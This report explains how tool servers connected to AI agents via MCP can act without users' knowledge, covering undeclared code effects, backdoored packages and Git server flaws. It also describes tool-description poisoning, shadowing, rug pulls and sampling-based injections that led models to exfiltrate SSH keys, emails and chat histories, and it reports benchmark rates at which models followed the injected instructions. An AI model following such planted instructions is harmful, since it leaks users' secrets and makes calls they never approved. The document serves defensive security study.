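# Hidden side effects in AI agent tool calls: how tool servers act without the user's knowledge, and how this is detected and restricted

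## How an agent calls a tool and what the user can see

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching files, querying a database or sending email. The model only produces text, so to act it needs tools, which are functions in ordinary software that it can request by name. Separate programs called tool servers usually supply these functions and run their code.

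Besides returning a result, that code can write a file, change a setting or send data over the network. A side effect is any such change or transfer other than the returned result. Many side effects are the reason for having the tool, as when an email tool sends a message. This report covers the ones the user does not know about. How they arise depends on what each program does during a call and how much of that appears on the user's screen.

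### From plugins to a common protocol

*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools lists the steps, while the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email by hand. Developers first closed this gap one product at a time, by writing custom connectors to particular services or using programming frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen. Both routes took a lot of work, as *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out. OpenAI gave ChatGPT plugins and later replaced them with AI Actions. Model providers also introduced function calling, in which a developer sends the model a list of function definitions and the model answers with a function name and arguments in a fixed format. This gave models a set way to request a tool, but each developer still had to build and connect the tools.

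In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for that connection. According to Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on a security research blog, the main difference from earlier arrangements is that the application discovers tools at run time. It requests a list of available tools from the server, so a user can add a server that the application's developers have never heard of. By August 2025 more than 16,000 servers were publicly available, most of them from community developers, according to Zhao and colleagues.

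The current version of the protocol is dated 2026-07-28. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits when it announced this version. The new version removes the opening handshake and sessions, so each request is now self-contained. It also deprecates sampling, which lets a server request text from the host's model, but sampling will keep working for at least twelve months.

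### One call, step by step

The user works in the host, an application such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The host runs the agent and shows its activity. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) also requires the host to enforce consent and security policy. For each server, the host runs a component called a client, which manages the connection. The server offers the tools and executes them. The model chooses which tools to call, and all its requests pass through the host.

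*Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that defines calls, uses a weather tool as its example. Suppose a user in New York asks whether to take a coat.

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a description of each tool: here the name `get_weather`, the text "Get current weather information for a location", and an input format with one required field for a city name or zip code.
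2. The host puts this description into the model's prompt. Embrace The Red got Claude Desktop to reveal the relevant part of its prompt, and found the servers' tool descriptions and parameter names there. Text from a server thus reaches the model once the user has enabled the server, before any call.
3. The model judges that the tool fits the question and proposes a call to `get_weather` with the location "New York".
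4. The host may ask the user for permission.
5. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments, and the server runs its code.
6. The server returns a result, in this case a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The host passes it to the model, which calls another tool or writes the user an answer.

Step 4 is optional. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that the client show the inputs before the call to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. Both recommendations use the word SHOULD, which in technical standards allows exceptions, unlike MUST. Hosts do make exceptions. In Microsoft's code editor VS Code, for example, the user can approve a single use of a tool or grant broader approval. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* also describes a global setting that removes the prompts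 in every workspace.

To limit what servers can see, MCP keeps the full conversation with the host and gives each server only the context it needs. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "visibility gap" in the other direction: the model reads a tool's description but cannot inspect its code, and MCP has no mechanism to check that the two agree. Zhao and colleagues add that in common implementations the host cannot see the code either. When the model picks `get_weather`, it relies entirely on the description written by the server's author.

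### Local and remote servers

What a tool can access depends heavily on where its code runs. Anthropic first designed MCP for a single application talking to a program on the same computer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now oversees the protocol. Local servers usually still work this way. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client starts the server as a separate process and communicates with it through the process's standard input and output, which carry only protocol messages. The process can also open files and network connections like any other program, and this activity doesn't appear in the messages.

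According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, local servers run with the same privileges as the client, which usually means the user's own file permissions. Unless a sandbox confines the process, even a weather server can read the user's documents and stored passwords. Zhao and colleagues observe that a local server's startup code runs before the model or the user has done anything with it, and that most hosts relaunch every configured server each time they start, without asking the user again.

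A remote server runs on another party's machine, and the host reaches it through a web address. The server has no direct access to the user's disk, but it receives the arguments of each call and any access to online accounts that the user has granted. The user cannot see what happens to the arguments after that, because the operator controls both the code and the machine. The operator can also change a tool at any time. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* contrasts this with local packages, which change only when the user installs an update, so the user has a chance to review what is new, though Schneider thinks few people do. Zhao and colleagues describe launch settings that fetch the latest package at every start, which can remove that chance.

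A server that runs locally may still send everything it receives to a remote service, so users can't assume that their data stays on their own machine.

### Three accounts of one call

There are therefore three accounts of any call, and they may not agree. Shi and colleagues give an example close to the one in the specification, in which a tool's description mentions only weather queries but its code also records those queries.

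| Account | Where it comes from | In the weather example |
|---|---|---|
| What the server declared | The tool description, written by the server's author | The tool looks up the weather |
| What the host displayed | The host's interface | At most the tool's name, its inputs and its result |
| What the process did | The code as it ran | It looked up the weather, saved the city in a usage history, updated a user profile and reported the query to an analytics service |

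A side effect is hidden when a tool's code produces it but the tool's description doesn't disclose it and the host doesn't show it. Shi and colleagues say that a tool has undeclared side effects when the set of effects its code produces, *A*, is not contained in the set its description discloses, *D*. A tool whose description warns of a file deletion that never happens still passes this test, because only effects missing from the description count. If *S* is the set of effects that the host shows, the hidden effects are those in *A* but in neither *D* nor *S*.

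A host may not show the user even the full content of the messages it sends itself. In July and early August 2026, Cursor's approval prompt showed the tool's name but not its arguments. Users on the company's forum, in the thread *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, complained that they had to approve database commands and file deletions without knowing which command or which file. A reply in a second thread, *Reading content of mcp tool calls*, confirmed that users could not review the input in the interface and suggested asking the agent to state the exact arguments in the chat before calling the tool. This is a weak substitute because nothing guarantees that the call will match what the agent stated. One user reported that the arguments were visible again in version 3.15.12, built on 7 August. In VS Code, the user can expand the confirmation dialog to read the inputs, according to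 VS Code's *Use tools with agents*.

The display can also leave out detail from results. Version 2.1.81 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to fold calls that read or search into a single line with the server's name, according to an issue in nhcarrigan's repository for Hikari Desktop, a program that processes Claude Code's output. This is a reasonable way to keep a long session readable, but users see the detail only if they press a key to expand the line.

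Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious test server with a tool that summarised code, and connected it to a coding assistant that it does not name. Through sampling, the server had the model write a piece of fiction along with each summary. The assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so the user saw only an ordinary summary in the chat but paid for about 1,000 extra words. The fiction was visible only in the server's raw console output. Unit 42 cautions that this depended on how one host presents results, and that others may show more.

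### Undeclared effects and covert calls

Hidden side effects come about in two ways. The first is an undeclared effect, which is a side effect of a tool's own code that the tool's description does not disclose. For example, when the user asked for the weather, the model called the right tool with the right argument, but the weather tool's code also recorded a usage history.

A covert call is a tool call that a server induces the model to make, and that the user did not request and is unlikely to notice. In another experiment, Unit 42's summariser produced one by inserting an instruction into the text it sent to the model. The model then called a second tool, `writeFile`, which saved the output to a file on the user's disk. The model's reply mentioned the file, but in the middle of the summary, where few readers would notice it. The malicious server supplied `writeFile` itself in this experiment,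 but Unit 42 notes that an ordinary file-management server could also have supplied it.

A tool called `writeFile` does what its description suggests when it writes a file. But the user had asked for a summary, and the summariser's description didn't mention saving it, so the user had no reason to expect a file.

The two mechanisms also leave different traces. A covert call passes through the host as a normal `tools/call` request, so the host can show, stop or record it. An undeclared effect happens inside the server's process or on the remote operator's machine and produces no protocol message of its own. A user who reads every argument before approving `get_weather` for New York still learns nothing about the analytics report.

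### Malice, carelessness and misuse

Some server developers intend to deceive users. Zhao and colleagues model an attacker who publishes a server on a public platform under an appealing name, with instructions that make it easy to install. The attacker controls the code and the documentation, follows the protocol correctly and may even build the server with the official software development kit. Correct MCP messages are therefore poor evidence that a server's developer is honest.

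Other authors are merely careless. Shi and colleagues describe code that changes while its description stays the same, and effects that nobody thought to document. The developer of the weather tool may well have seen the usage history as a convenience for later recommendations. One of the real servers they examined had a tool for converting a "local PDF file" to text, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. Perhaps "local" only meant that the file starts out on the user's disk. A malicious author could publish the same code, so the upload alone does not reveal whether the author was malicious or careless, and the difference may not matter much to a user whose confidential contract was uploaded. Bugs can also cause unintended harm, and MCP's security guidance lists irrecoverable data loss from faults in legitimate servers among the risks of running them locally.

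In the remaining cases, the tool works as described but the arguments passed to it cause harm. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a malicious memo tool and an ordinary email tool. When the user asks the agent to save a memo, the memo tool saves it and returns an instruction to email it to an outside address. The model complies, and the email tool sends the memo as designed. Security researchers call a program like this email tool a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Harmful arguments can also occur without an attacker, as when a model mistakenly picks the wrong folder to delete, and the Cursor users wanted to see the arguments for much the same reason. A reviewer would find no fault in the email tool's source code, because the outside address enters only with the call.

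## Tools whose own code does more than they say

Zhao and colleagues use the term tool logic attack for an undeclared effect that a server's author builds in on purpose. Tool logic is the code in the function a server runs when it receives a call. Neither the host nor the model has access to this code, and a function that sends an email can exchange the same messages with the host as one that also sends a copy to a stranger.

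The arguments a model passes to a tool often contain information worth stealing. An email tool needs the recipient, subject and text, and a malicious function can forward all of them to an attacker before it sends the email. A malicious function on a local server can also tamper with the user's files. Zhao and colleagues add that an author can put one malicious tool among several useful ones, which makes it hard for users to notice.

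A coding agent could read a local server's source files if the user asked it to, but an ordinary tool call doesn't trigger this. A remote server's source may not be available to the agent at all.

### Tests with a malicious server

Zhao and colleagues built twelve malicious servers, one for each category of attack in their classification, and installed them locally. They tested the servers on ten combinations of host and model. The hosts were Claude Desktop, Cursor and a simple application they built with the open-source framework fast-agent, and the models were five leading ones of the time (GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They ran each attack 15 times per combination, in a new conversation each time. They counted a trial as a success if the server achieved its intended effect, such as leaking data, and neither the host nor the model blocked it.

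The tool logic attack succeeded every time in all ten combinations. Zhao and colleagues explain that hosts don't check whether a server's behaviour matches what it declared.

Attacks that work through text gave less uniform results. A poisoned tool description, for example, works only if the model follows it, and it never succeeded with GPT-4o in Cursor. The choice of model and the host's instructions to it can affect whether such an attack works, but they make no difference when the harmful step is inside the function, because that code runs after the model has made a reasonable tool call.

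The 100% figure comes from a single server that the researchers wrote for this category, and none of the three hosts had a check that could have stopped it. The 150 trials are therefore closer to one demonstration repeated 150 times than to a sample of real attacks. Newer models are much more capable than these five, but they don't receive the code either, so the result is unlikely to change.

### The postmark-mcp case

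A real case came to light in September 2025. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, had an MCP server on the code-sharing site GitHub that let agents send emails, use templates and track campaigns. Postmark says it had not published this server on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. Another developer copied the code and published it there as `postmark-mcp`.

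The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, describes the developer as a software engineer from Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The Hacker News (2025) reports that he also maintained 31 other npm packages.

Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp worked as advertised. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first release to 15 September and the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but this one changed after two days. That is little time to build a reputation, so users probably trusted the package mainly because it had Postmark's name and worked.

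Version 1.0.16 added one line of code, line 231. It put a fixed outside address in the blind-copy field of outgoing emails, which the other recipients cannot see. Snyk published the full code of a slightly later version, 1.0.18, which makes it possible to check what the model and host could have known:

- The tool, `sendEmail`, had no explanatory text at all, only its name and labelled input fields. The fields covered the recipient, subject, body, attachments and a few other details, but not blind copies.
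- After sending, the function returned a success message with an ID, the intended recipient and the subject.
- The server's own log messages also left out the extra address.

A user who read every tool call's arguments and results would have seen a correct email going to the correct person. The blind copies could still show up in the email logs, which Koi and Snyk told affected users to check.

Koi wrote that the package copied every email. In the code of version 1.0.18, however, the extra address is in `sendEmail` but not in a second tool that sends emails from templates.

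Koi sells software that monitors packages for changes in behaviour, and that software flagged version 1.0.16. Koi's researchers examined the code and contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the malicious release. A day later, the package had an entry in OSV, a public database of malicious software (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Deleting the package only prevented new installations, and existing ones kept sending blind copies of emails until someone uninstalled them.

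### How many emails?

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the attacker. The calculation has two steps:

1. 1,500 downloads a week × 20% in active use = 300 organisations
2. 300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Only the number of downloads is a measurement. The 20% and the 10 to 50 emails are assumptions, as Koi acknowledges. Koi also assumes, without stating it, that each active download is a separate organisation. One organisation may download a package many times, for example because its host fetches the latest version at every start.

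The Hacker News reports a total of 1,643 downloads. The package was on npm for about ten days, so 1,500 a week covers roughly its whole time there and was never a steady rate. Using the total barely changes the estimate (about 3,300 to 16,400 emails a day), although it includes downloads of the clean versions. The share in active use matters far more. If it was 2% instead of 20%, the estimate falls to between 300 and 1,500 emails a day, which fits the download figures equally well. Thousands of stolen emails a day is therefore a plausible guess about exposure rather than a count.

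### Backdoors that need no call

The line in `postmark-mcp` took effect only when the model called the tool. Attackers have since published packages whose hidden code runs earlier, when the user installs the package or when the host starts the server.

Days after its first report, Koi described an npm package, `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, that offered a working tool for running commands on the user's computer. The first version, from 6 September 2025, was clean. An update on 30 September added two reverse shells, which are connections that an infected machine opens to an attacker's server so that the attacker can run commands on that machine. The first opened during installation, through an npm feature that runs a script automatically, and the second opened when the server ran. The first therefore worked even if the developer never used the package, and the second still worked if a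 company blocked installation scripts.

The security company Checkmarx reported this package to npm on 1 October, and npm removed it. Checkmarx notes that the attacker gained the privileges of whoever installed or ran the package, and that private registries and caches might still supply it.

Three more packages from the same campaign turned up on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python. Korolevski (2025), in *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*, counted 1,600 downloads in total. The packages opened the reverse shell just before starting the MCP server. Unusually, the documentation mentioned, in Chinese, that the server would connect to a specified address when it started. Korolevski suspects that the attacker declared this to make the connection look harmless. The disclosure was in a file for human readers, not in the tool description the model receives, and it omitted the fact that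 someone at that address could take control of the machine.

Some later packages relied on little more than a familiar name. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), a database entry from June, describes `mcp-server-postgres`, which imitated the official server for the Postgres database and sent out information about the user's machine when installed. OSV's *MAL-2026-11472* (2026), from July, covers `mcp-server-boilerplate`, which had nothing to do with MCP apart from its name and collected the email addresses of whoever installed it.

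Attackers can also tamper with genuine packages, so avoiding imitations doesn't remove the risk. Zanki (2026) reports in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that attackers altered packages for MemOS, an open-source system that gives AI agents a memory. The altered packages installed programs that stole developers' passwords and other secrets.

In the most recent case, from November 2026, two fake servers on GitHub supposedly let agents check a user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Apiiro. The user had to follow instructions to download the server and add it to the host's configuration. Once the host launched it, a background process started. In Apiiro's test on Windows, this process fetched an encrypted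 file of about 10 MB after some 18 seconds. The malware included a data-stealing program and a clipboard hijacker, which typically replaces a cryptocurrency address the user has copied with one belonging to the attacker.

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) also reports that the malware starts before the agent's first tool call. ThreatRoundup points out that approval prompts for tools therefore don't help. The hijacker's 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February, but Apiiro linked the operation to 36 live repositories, so the two fake servers may account for only part of the money.

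Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of attack by putting malicious code in a server's startup routine, and it also succeeded in every trial.

### An honest server with unchecked arguments

Anthropic's Git server, `mcp-server-git`, which was not written maliciously, lets an agent use Git, a program that records the history of the files in a folder. A folder tracked this way is called a repository. To record a change, the user first stages a file, which copies its current contents into Git's storage, and then commits it. A diff shows changes line by line.

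The server's `git_init` tool created a repository in whatever folder the call named. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains how an attacker could exploit this flaw (CVE-2025-68143) without access to the user's machine. The attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as a project's documentation or a web page, that lead the model to call `git_init` on a sensitive folder. This could be the folder that holds the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Once that folder is a repository, the agent can stage its files and request a diff, which returns the keys as text.

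Each of these calls is ordinary Git use. `git_init` creates repositories, and the later calls stage and display files inside the repository they name. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *My Credentials, Please* that checking whether those later calls stayed inside their repository would have found nothing wrong. The mistake came earlier, when the server created a repository outside the folder the user meant it to work in. Users could name that folder in the server's settings, but Cyata found that the server never compared it with the path in a call.

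The keys end up in the model's context, so an attacker would need a further step to get them out. This may be why Anthropic marked Cyata's first report, submitted on 24 June 2025, as only "informative" a day later. In July the researchers sent a second report, which showed that an attacker could combine `git_init` with a file-writing tool to run code on the user's machine. Anthropic then reopened the case and accepted it in September.

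The maintainers fixed the flaw by removing `git_init` in version 2025.9.25. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the server was intended to work only on existing repositories.

A second flaw, CVE-2026-27735, was in `git_add`, the tool that stages files. The repository was legitimate in this case, but the server didn't check that the files were inside it. It passed the file names to GitPython, a Python library that accepted paths leading outside the folder, so the server would stage a password file from elsewhere on the disk. The response to this call didn't contain the file, but a later call to `git_diff_staged` returned its contents. Huang and colleagues confirmed this on an unpatched server with a fake credential file planted outside the repository. A user could also leak the file without viewing the diff, by committing the staged changes and sending them to a shared repository.

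Version 2026.1.14 fixed this by passing the file names to Git's own command-line program, which rejects files outside the repository, according to OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026). The entry also lists version 2025.12.18 as vulnerable. Cyata had told users to upgrade to that version because of the earlier flaws, so those who did were still exposed to this one.

There is no sign that attackers used either flaw before its publication. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation of the `git_init` flaw as "none" in December 2025, in MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025). It gave the same assessment for the `git_add` flaw two months later, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026).

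Shi and colleagues test for undeclared effects by checking whether the code's effects go beyond those in the description. This test does not fit these flaws well, since `git_add` is described as staging files and it staged a file. Huang and colleagues offer a definition that takes the target into account. Let Reach(*t*) be all the file reads and writes that an attacker can cause by influencing the arguments of a tool *t*. Let *B*(*t*; *d*) be the reads and writes justified by the tool's description and by the deployment *d*, meaning how and where the user has set up the server. They call it filesystem capability laundering when Reach(*t*) is not contained in *B*(*t*; *d*).

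The hard part is working out *B*, because most servers don't specify it. A folder named in the settings is good evidence of what the user intended, but a tool's name is weak evidence. For `git_add`, the chosen repository is a fairly clear boundary.

Both fixes changed the server's code but not the permissions its process ran with. The patched server could still read the user's SSH keys, so another unchecked argument could expose them again.

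In both `postmark-mcp` and the Git server, the model made valid calls to tools that the user had accepted, but the server did more than it should have when carrying them out. An attentive user would have had a better chance of noticing this with the Git server, because the path to the sensitive folder or file appeared in the call's arguments, while the blind copy in `postmark-mcp` did not. The user could still have noticed only if the host displayed the path and they realised that Git had no reason to access it.

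## Servers that lead the model to make calls the user did not ask for

An attacker could exploit the Git server only if the model read hostile instructions somewhere, such as on a web page. An attacker who writes a malicious tool server can supply such instructions directly, in a prompt from the server, a tool description or the result of a call. If the model follows them, it makes calls without the user's knowledge, often with tools from other, legitimate servers.

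### Prompts written by the server

A tool server sometimes needs a language model, for example to summarise files. Sampling lets it use the model the user already has. The server sends the host a `sampling/createMessage` request with a list of messages and, optionally, a system prompt, which tells the model how to behave. The host passes these to the model and returns the answer to the server. The server's developer doesn't need an account with a model provider, because the user pays for the generated text.

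Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* recommends that the host let the user deny each request, edit the prompt before the model receives it, and review the answer before the server receives it. Like the recommendations for ordinary tool calls, these use the word SHOULD, so a host can comply with the specification without showing the user the prompt or the answer.

Unit 42 investigated what a malicious server could do with sampling. Its researchers assumed that the host, client and model work correctly and that only the server is hostile, either from the start or because an attacker has taken it over. They excluded software bugs and the question of how an attacker persuades someone to install the server. They added a tool called `code_summarizer` to "everything", a server Anthropic wrote to demonstrate all of MCP's features. Unit 42 withheld the name of the coding assistant it tested because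 others that support sampling might have the same weakness.

In this setup, the server caused the covert `writeFile` call by adding an instruction to its sampling request for a summary. The user never explicitly agreed to the new file, and the only sign of it in the chat was the remark in the middle of the summary.

In one companion experiment, the added instruction produced the hidden fiction that the user paid for. In the other, it made the model include an instruction to talk like a pirate in its answer, and the assistant kept talking like a pirate when answering follow-up questions.

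The host's display determines how well such effects stay hidden. The file write would have been much easier to spot in a host that lists every call on its own line. Unit 42 ran all three experiments on one product and reports no repeated trials, so the experiments show that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. Few hosts support sampling in any case, as Van Gent (2026) notes in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, a proposal to change the protocol.

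### Instructions in a tool's description

Models need tool descriptions to choose a tool. On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker can hide instructions in these descriptions, and named the attack "tool poisoning". Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gives the example of a calculator tool that takes two numbers to add and has a third input field for a note. The tool's description contains instructions to read the user's private SSH key and a Cursor configuration file, which often holds passwords for other services, and copy their contents into the note. It also contains an instruction to distract the user by explaining how addition works.

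In Cursor, the model followed these instructions. It read the files and sent their contents to the malicious server as an ordinary argument to the calculator. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the key was not visible, even after the user expanded the approval dialog.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with another calculator. The calculator's description contained a false technical reason for sending all emails to a different address. The model then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named the recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, because one server's description changes how the model uses another server's tool. The attack works even if the user never asks for a calculation. The activity log showed only the trusted email tool, and the wrong address appeared only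 in the arguments of its calls.

*Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that approval prompts come too late to keep instructions in tool descriptions from reaching the model, because the model receives the descriptions before it calls any tool. In its example, a description contained an instruction to put a certain prefix before every command on the user's computer, with a made-up reason for doing so. The prefix was itself a command that let anyone with an account on the machine read and change the user's files. The hosts and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools.

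The instructions can also stay inactive until a trigger appears. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack in which a tool's description tells the model to forward the whole conversation to the attacker, but only when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". MCP is supposed to keep the conversation away from servers, but this protection fails if the model can copy the conversation into a tool call's arguments.

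A poisoned tool description can cause harm even if the model makes no tool call. Trail of Bits warns that it could lead the model to write code with subtle security flaws or to leave out security warnings, and a host that checks only tool calls would miss both.

### How often models comply

These demonstrations date from 2025, and models have changed a great deal since. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models between 22 and 24 July 2026. It combined each model with 12 setups and 45 attack scenarios, giving 18 × 12 × 45 = 9,720 combinations. Eleven of the setups used different frameworks, which are programming libraries that connect a model to its tools. The twelfth used OpenAI's programming interface with no framework, for comparison.

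In each trial, the agent had access to an honest server with five tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was harmless. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out a hostile step, such as reading a planted file or making a call that included the attacker's address. Most earlier benchmarks counted any matching call the model produced, whether or not it ran.

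The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 trials that produced a verdict (22.9%). The secret verifiably reached the attacker's web server in 255 trials (2.8%). That figure probably underestimates real leaks, because in 1,067 of the other successful attacks, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools. The test versions of these tools only recorded the call, but a real attacker would have received everything in the arguments.

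The differences between models were very large:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible explanation for the difference is how much each company invests in training its models to resist. They also caution that a new technique could work better than the low rates suggest, because the scenarios come from published techniques, which some models may have met in training. The researchers did not measure how well the models did the same tasks without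 an attack, so a model that is bad at using tools might look resistant.

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description as the reason. But recognising an attack did not always prevent it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed ten times, and in four of those it pointed out the attack in the description before making the call anyway.

Success also depended on how the instructions were written. Instructions in invisible characters failed in all 209 trials. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement worked in 66.0% of trials, possibly because companies train their models to refuse mainly in English.

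The frameworks contributed little. With eight of the eleven, between 23.4% and 26.1% of attacks succeeded, against 25.3% with no framework at all. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all eleven and found nothing designed to detect poisoned descriptions. The exceptions had other causes:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server reused an honest tool's name.
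- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the models requested. The models still produced those calls, so the researchers advise against treating AG2 as a secure choice.
- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as Python code, and the researchers suspect that this bypasses training based on the usual format.

Averages over all 18 models hide some variation. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the eight similar frameworks and the plain interface, so a developer can't assume that a model's rate in one framework will hold in another.

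### Differences between hosts

A finished application adds its own interface and instructions to the model, so its results may differ from those of a framework. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven hosts in November 2025 with four poisoned tools. One was a slightly modified version of Invariant Labs' calculator, and another was a logging tool described as one the model must call before any other. The third led the model to create a link with a misleading label, and the fourth led it to download and run a script.

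The researchers graded 16 of the 28 combinations as safe, seven as partial and five as unsafe. They graded Cursor unsafe in all four tests. With the logging tool, for example, it recorded the user's requests and every later tool call in a file without the user noticing. The fifth unsafe grade went to Cline, a VS Code extension, which ran the script.

These are single grades rather than success rates, and some reflect things other than the host's defences. Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly instructed to, so this test is weak evidence about covert calls. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the model could not create a link with a hidden destination. Cursor ran several models under its default setting, while most of the other hosts ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Cursor's poor results may be partly due to the models.

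Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that all deliberate resistance comes from the model. These conclusions are closer than they appear, because Huang and colleagues attribute the success of Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue in the file-reading test to refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five of the seven hosts did not check descriptions at all when the user added a server, and the other two did so only partly. Claude Code used the same model but got only a partial grade in the file-reading test, so the host probably makes some difference. A user who wants protection from poisoned descriptions would still do best to choose the model first.

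### Descriptions that change after approval

A server can change its tool descriptions after the user approves it, so even a user who reads every description beforehand may not be safe. Security researchers call a change after approval a rug pull. In `postmark-mcp` the change was in the code, but a change in the description can be enough.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with an agent connected to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and a malicious server with a tool that returned a fact of the day. At the first launch, the fact tool had an accurate one-line description, which the user approved. At the second launch, the malicious server sent a new description with instructions to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's chat history. The host did not notify the user of the change.

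The agent never had to call the fact tool. When the user sent a message, the host showed an approval prompt for the trusted WhatsApp tool, with an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like the text "Hi". The chat history was in the same field, but too far to the right to see without scrolling. Invariant Labs points out that a sandbox around the malicious server would not have helped, because the attack relied entirely on the model following the tool description.

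Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, which the model read when listing the user's chats. This attack also worked, though it took more effort. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description.

#### Deadbugz

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a delayed change of this kind, which the security company Pillar Security found in an active campaign in August 2026. The server, `productivity-suite`, offered two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. It counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, sent different text whenever the client requested the server's tool list or prompt templates (ready-made prompts that a server can offer). The new text contained instructions to look for SSH keys, passwords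 for cloud services and the user's command history, and to hide this from the user.

Because of the delay, a quick inspection misses this behavior. A reviewer who connects to the server, reads the descriptions and tries each tool once makes only two calls, too few to trigger it.

The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. One GitHub account submitted 23 of them to unrelated AI and software projects within 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration. Four made the host run a hidden file on the developer's own computer, and two submitted the server to directories or lists. When Pillar reviewed the pull requests, 19 were closed and four were still open. None had been merged through GitHub's merge function.

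Fogel reports no victims of the campaign, but there may have been some. The server was publicly reachable, so a developer could have connected to it even if no pull request was merged, and a maintainer could have copied the change by hand. The server's code could optionally report new connections and triggered attacks to a chosen address, so the attacker may know more than Pillar does. It is also unclear how many models would have followed the server's instructions. Pillar sent harmless requests and confirmed that the text changed, but Fogel doesn't report a test with an agent that had real files to steal.

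The changed text might not reach the model. The Deadbugz server could announce a new tool list, but hosts handle such announcements differently. In the Cursor forum thread *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user complained that Cursor's command-line version ignored them until the next restart. The user wanted the updates for a legitimate purpose, to load tools only when needed. Ignoring the announcements would keep new tool descriptions out of a running session, but it would not stop Invariant Labs' fact tool, which took effect only after a restart.

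Delays like these are common in attacks on agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found that attackers often insert hostile content well before it takes effect. A single check at installation can therefore come too early.

### What the July 2026 version changes

The protocol's maintainers have deprecated sampling, mainly because of low adoption and the work of implementing it properly, according to Van Gent's proposal. The proposal also notes that servers can contact a model provider directly. It describes sampling as the most security-sensitive of the three features it deprecates, because a server can use it to inject instructions and extract data.

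For now, the deprecation of sampling is only an annotation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers can remove sampling no earlier than the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, and they may wait longer (Model Context Protocol, *Deprecated Features*, 2026).

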